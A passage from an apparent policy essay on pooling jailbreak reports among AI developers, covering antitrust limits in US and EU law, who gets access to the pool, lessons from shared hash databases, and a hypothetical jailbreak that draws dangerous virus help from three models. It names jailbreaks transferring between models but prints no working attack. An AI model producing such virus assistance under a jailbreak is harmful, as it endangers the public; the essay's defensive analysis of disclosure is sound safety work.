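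Most antitrust experts on a panel described in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a new exemption, though many would welcome official guidance. They were considering agreements among companies to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities, which are much harder to defend than an exchange of jailbreaks. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a court could treat such an agreement as a plan to restrict output.

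Officials are sceptical too. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said combining regulation with an exemption sounded like "moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, said in September that the government was considering whether to update its cybersecurity guidance for AI. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*, he offered to meet any developer with a concern but said none had asked. OpenAI's head of global policy said the company had by then been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

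Companies that regard antitrust law as a serious obstacle should have accepted that offer. They could also ask the department for a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement. Such a letter worked for the energy companies, and a public request would force the Forum to explain its rules. A letter wouldn't remove all the risk, because private plaintiffs could still sue, as Mondaq notes. The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) describes a new lawsuit over an alleged agreement between leading developers to slow AI development.

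The government may also be more concerned about companies sharing data on copied models than data on jailbreaks. Data on copying could reveal how customers use each company's products. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, the antitrust division's previous acting head, declined to comment on the details of the companies' cooperation against Chinese copying but said his staff monitored the field.

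### What competitors may exchange under EU law

European law treats technical data similarly but is stricter about careless disclosure. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty forbids companies from coordinating in ways that restrict competition, even without a formal agreement. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors, revised in 2023, explain how this applies to exchanges of information.

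Merely receiving a competitor's commercially sensitive information can create a problem for a company, so the law firm Crowell & Moring (2024) advises the recipient to distance itself explicitly from the disclosure. For example, if Anthropic sent OpenAI a jailbreak report that also mentioned the price of Anthropic's next model, OpenAI should object in writing rather than just file the report.

According to Norton Rose Fulbright, the guidelines suggest having a trustee or a "clean team", a small group separated from the company's commercial staff, handle sensitive information. A trustee could remove customers' names and release plans from a jailbreak report before passing on the technique. The guidelines also say that companies pooling data should see only their own information and combined results from the others. This rule is about commercially sensitive data, so it shouldn't prevent members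 from seeing a technical description of an attack. Applying it to the jailbreaks themselves would make the pool nearly useless, because combined results don't show anyone how to block an attack.

### The dispute over who gets in

Members of a closed group say that wide access would destroy the trust they rely on. A larger group is also more likely to have a leak. Suppose each member company has an independent 1% chance of leaking the pool in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 6% with six members (1 − 0.99⁶) and about 45% with 60. The 1% is invented, but the risk would also rise quickly with membership for any similar figure.

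Outsiders reply that attackers can go wherever the defences are weakest. If jailbreaks transfer between models as prompt injections did in the contest Dziemian's team described, a jailbreak that Google has just blocked may still work on a small company's model. That company has fewer staff to find the weakness, and it can't meet the Forum's entry requirements.

All six members are American companies, so a French or Chinese developer has to learn about attacks some other way. American officials would be unlikely to want Anthropic to send Moonshot a working jailbreak for weapons information, since Moonshot could try it on Claude. But people all over the world can use Moonshot's models, and an attack on those models can hurt Americans too.

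Excluding developers from a pool could create an antitrust problem. Mondaq advises companies that cooperate on safety to check whether they are shutting out rivals. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical commentary, argues that companies that help set safety thresholds can influence whether competitors' models reach the market. A pool could have a similar effect if large customers bought only from developers with access to it. Published entry rules that any competent developer could meet would greatly weaken this objection.

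The trust argument is strong while no developer has blocked a working prompt, but much weaker once the members have protected their own models. Members could then send outsiders a description of the technique, as Microsoft did with some Chinese companies. Small developers could also test their filters on the pool's server without receiving the attacks. They will probably wait longest, since the Forum plans to start with other frontier companies.

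### Lessons from shared hash databases

Internet companies already share databases of digital fingerprints, one for terrorist videos and another for child abuse images. These databases are useful precedents because a wrong entry in either can affect people on several services.

| | Terrorist content | Child abuse material | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | GIFCT, a body founded by technology companies, whose board consists of member companies | Non-profits such as NCMEC in the US and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain | A body whose board consists of its six member companies |
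| Outside scrutiny | An advisory committee with people from governments and civil society, and a 2021 human rights review | Outside checks of both organisations' work, including an audit of NCMEC's list | No published audit |
| Appeal | Mainly through the service that removed the post | A formal process at the Internet Watch Foundation; otherwise often through the service | People can ask to see or erase their data |

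GIFCT is the closest model for the Forum, because the companies that contribute to the database also govern it. Its members share fingerprints instead of videos, so an outside auditor can't open an entry to see whether it belongs. Each company decides what to remove, but a user whose video is removed may never learn that it matched another company's entry.

Child abuse databases get stronger scrutiny. Reviewers hired for the audit of NCMEC's list checked more than half a million images and videos and confirmed that about 99.99% were illegal. An auditor of attack records could similarly rerun a sample of the prompts. Judging the people who wrote them would be harder, because child abuse images are illegal whoever has them, while a request for exploit code may come from a criminal or a security teacher.

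Mistakes can be hard to undo. In 2022, the New York Times reported on a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's groin for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, which were not in any database, and the company closed his account. The police cleared him, but Google refused to reopen the account. If companies had also shared his name as a suspect, he could have lost accounts elsewhere.

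Users need a way to appeal when developers pool data on suspicious accounts, but not when they pool only attack techniques, which don't identify users. The company that closes an account should tell the user if another company's report influenced the decision, unless this would endanger an investigation. If a reviewer then finds the report was wrong, the company that sent it should send a correction to everyone who received it.

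### One biological jailbreak and three developers

Suppose a researcher discovers that one jailbreak gets accurate, dangerous help with a virus from three models. The first is Anthropic's Claude. The second is Grok from SpaceXAI, which isn't a member of the Forum. The third is an open-weight model from a small company in Paris, and thousands of people have already downloaded it. She sends her report wherever the system in use requires.

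| System | Anthropic | SpaceXAI | Paris company | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed group | Gets the full report on Monday | Hears nothing from the group | Hears nothing from the group | The other five members get the prompt if and when Anthropic shares it |
| Clearinghouse | Gets the prompt and a severity grade after a specialist has checked the answers, perhaps on Thursday | Gets the same on Thursday | Gets the same on Thursday | Government bodies hear on Thursday, and the public gets a general account after the embargo |
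| Government | Hears when officials decide to call, perhaps within hours | Probably hears at about the same time | May hear later, through a European authority | The public may never hear |
| Open publication | Gets everything on Monday | Gets everything on Monday | Gets everything on Monday | Attackers also get everything on Monday |
| Data stays with the developer | Gets the full report on Monday | Gets at most a description, if Anthropic offers one | Gets at most a description, if Anthropic offers one | Nobody else hears |

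Anthropic could probably block the technique within ten days under any of these systems. In the closed group, the other two companies would have to learn about it from the researcher, and her bounty agreement may not clearly allow her to tell them. Privacy isn't a good reason for Anthropic to stay silent here, because she wrote the prompts herself and the report contains no customer conversations.

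The clearinghouse serves SpaceXAI and the Paris company best, but it delays Anthropic's fix by three days while the specialist checks the answers. It could avoid the delay by warning all three companies immediately and sending the grade later. An unconfirmed warning would still meet Barton-Cooper and Gleave's condition that everyone hear at the same time. SpaceXAI could ignore the clearinghouse more easily than it could ignore a government.

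Publishing the full prompt is the worst choice in this case, because no fix could reach the downloaded copies of the Paris company's model. Many supporters of open research would make an exception for a jailbreak like this one.

A private warning only partly helps the Paris company. The company can add a filter to its own website, train its next model to resist the technique, and ask the cloud companies that run the current model to install the filter. But the downloaded copies stay vulnerable, so an embargo that lasted until everyone had fixed the problem would never end. After a set period, the clearinghouse should disclose that the model is vulnerable, but keep the working prompt secret for as long as people still use the old copies.

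Some of the remaining protection has to come from outside the AI industry. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is requesting part of a dangerous virus. They would benefit from knowing which virus a jailbreak concerned, but they don't need to see the jailbreak itself. A government agency is probably best placed to tell them, because it can warn them in confidence without revealing which models failed.
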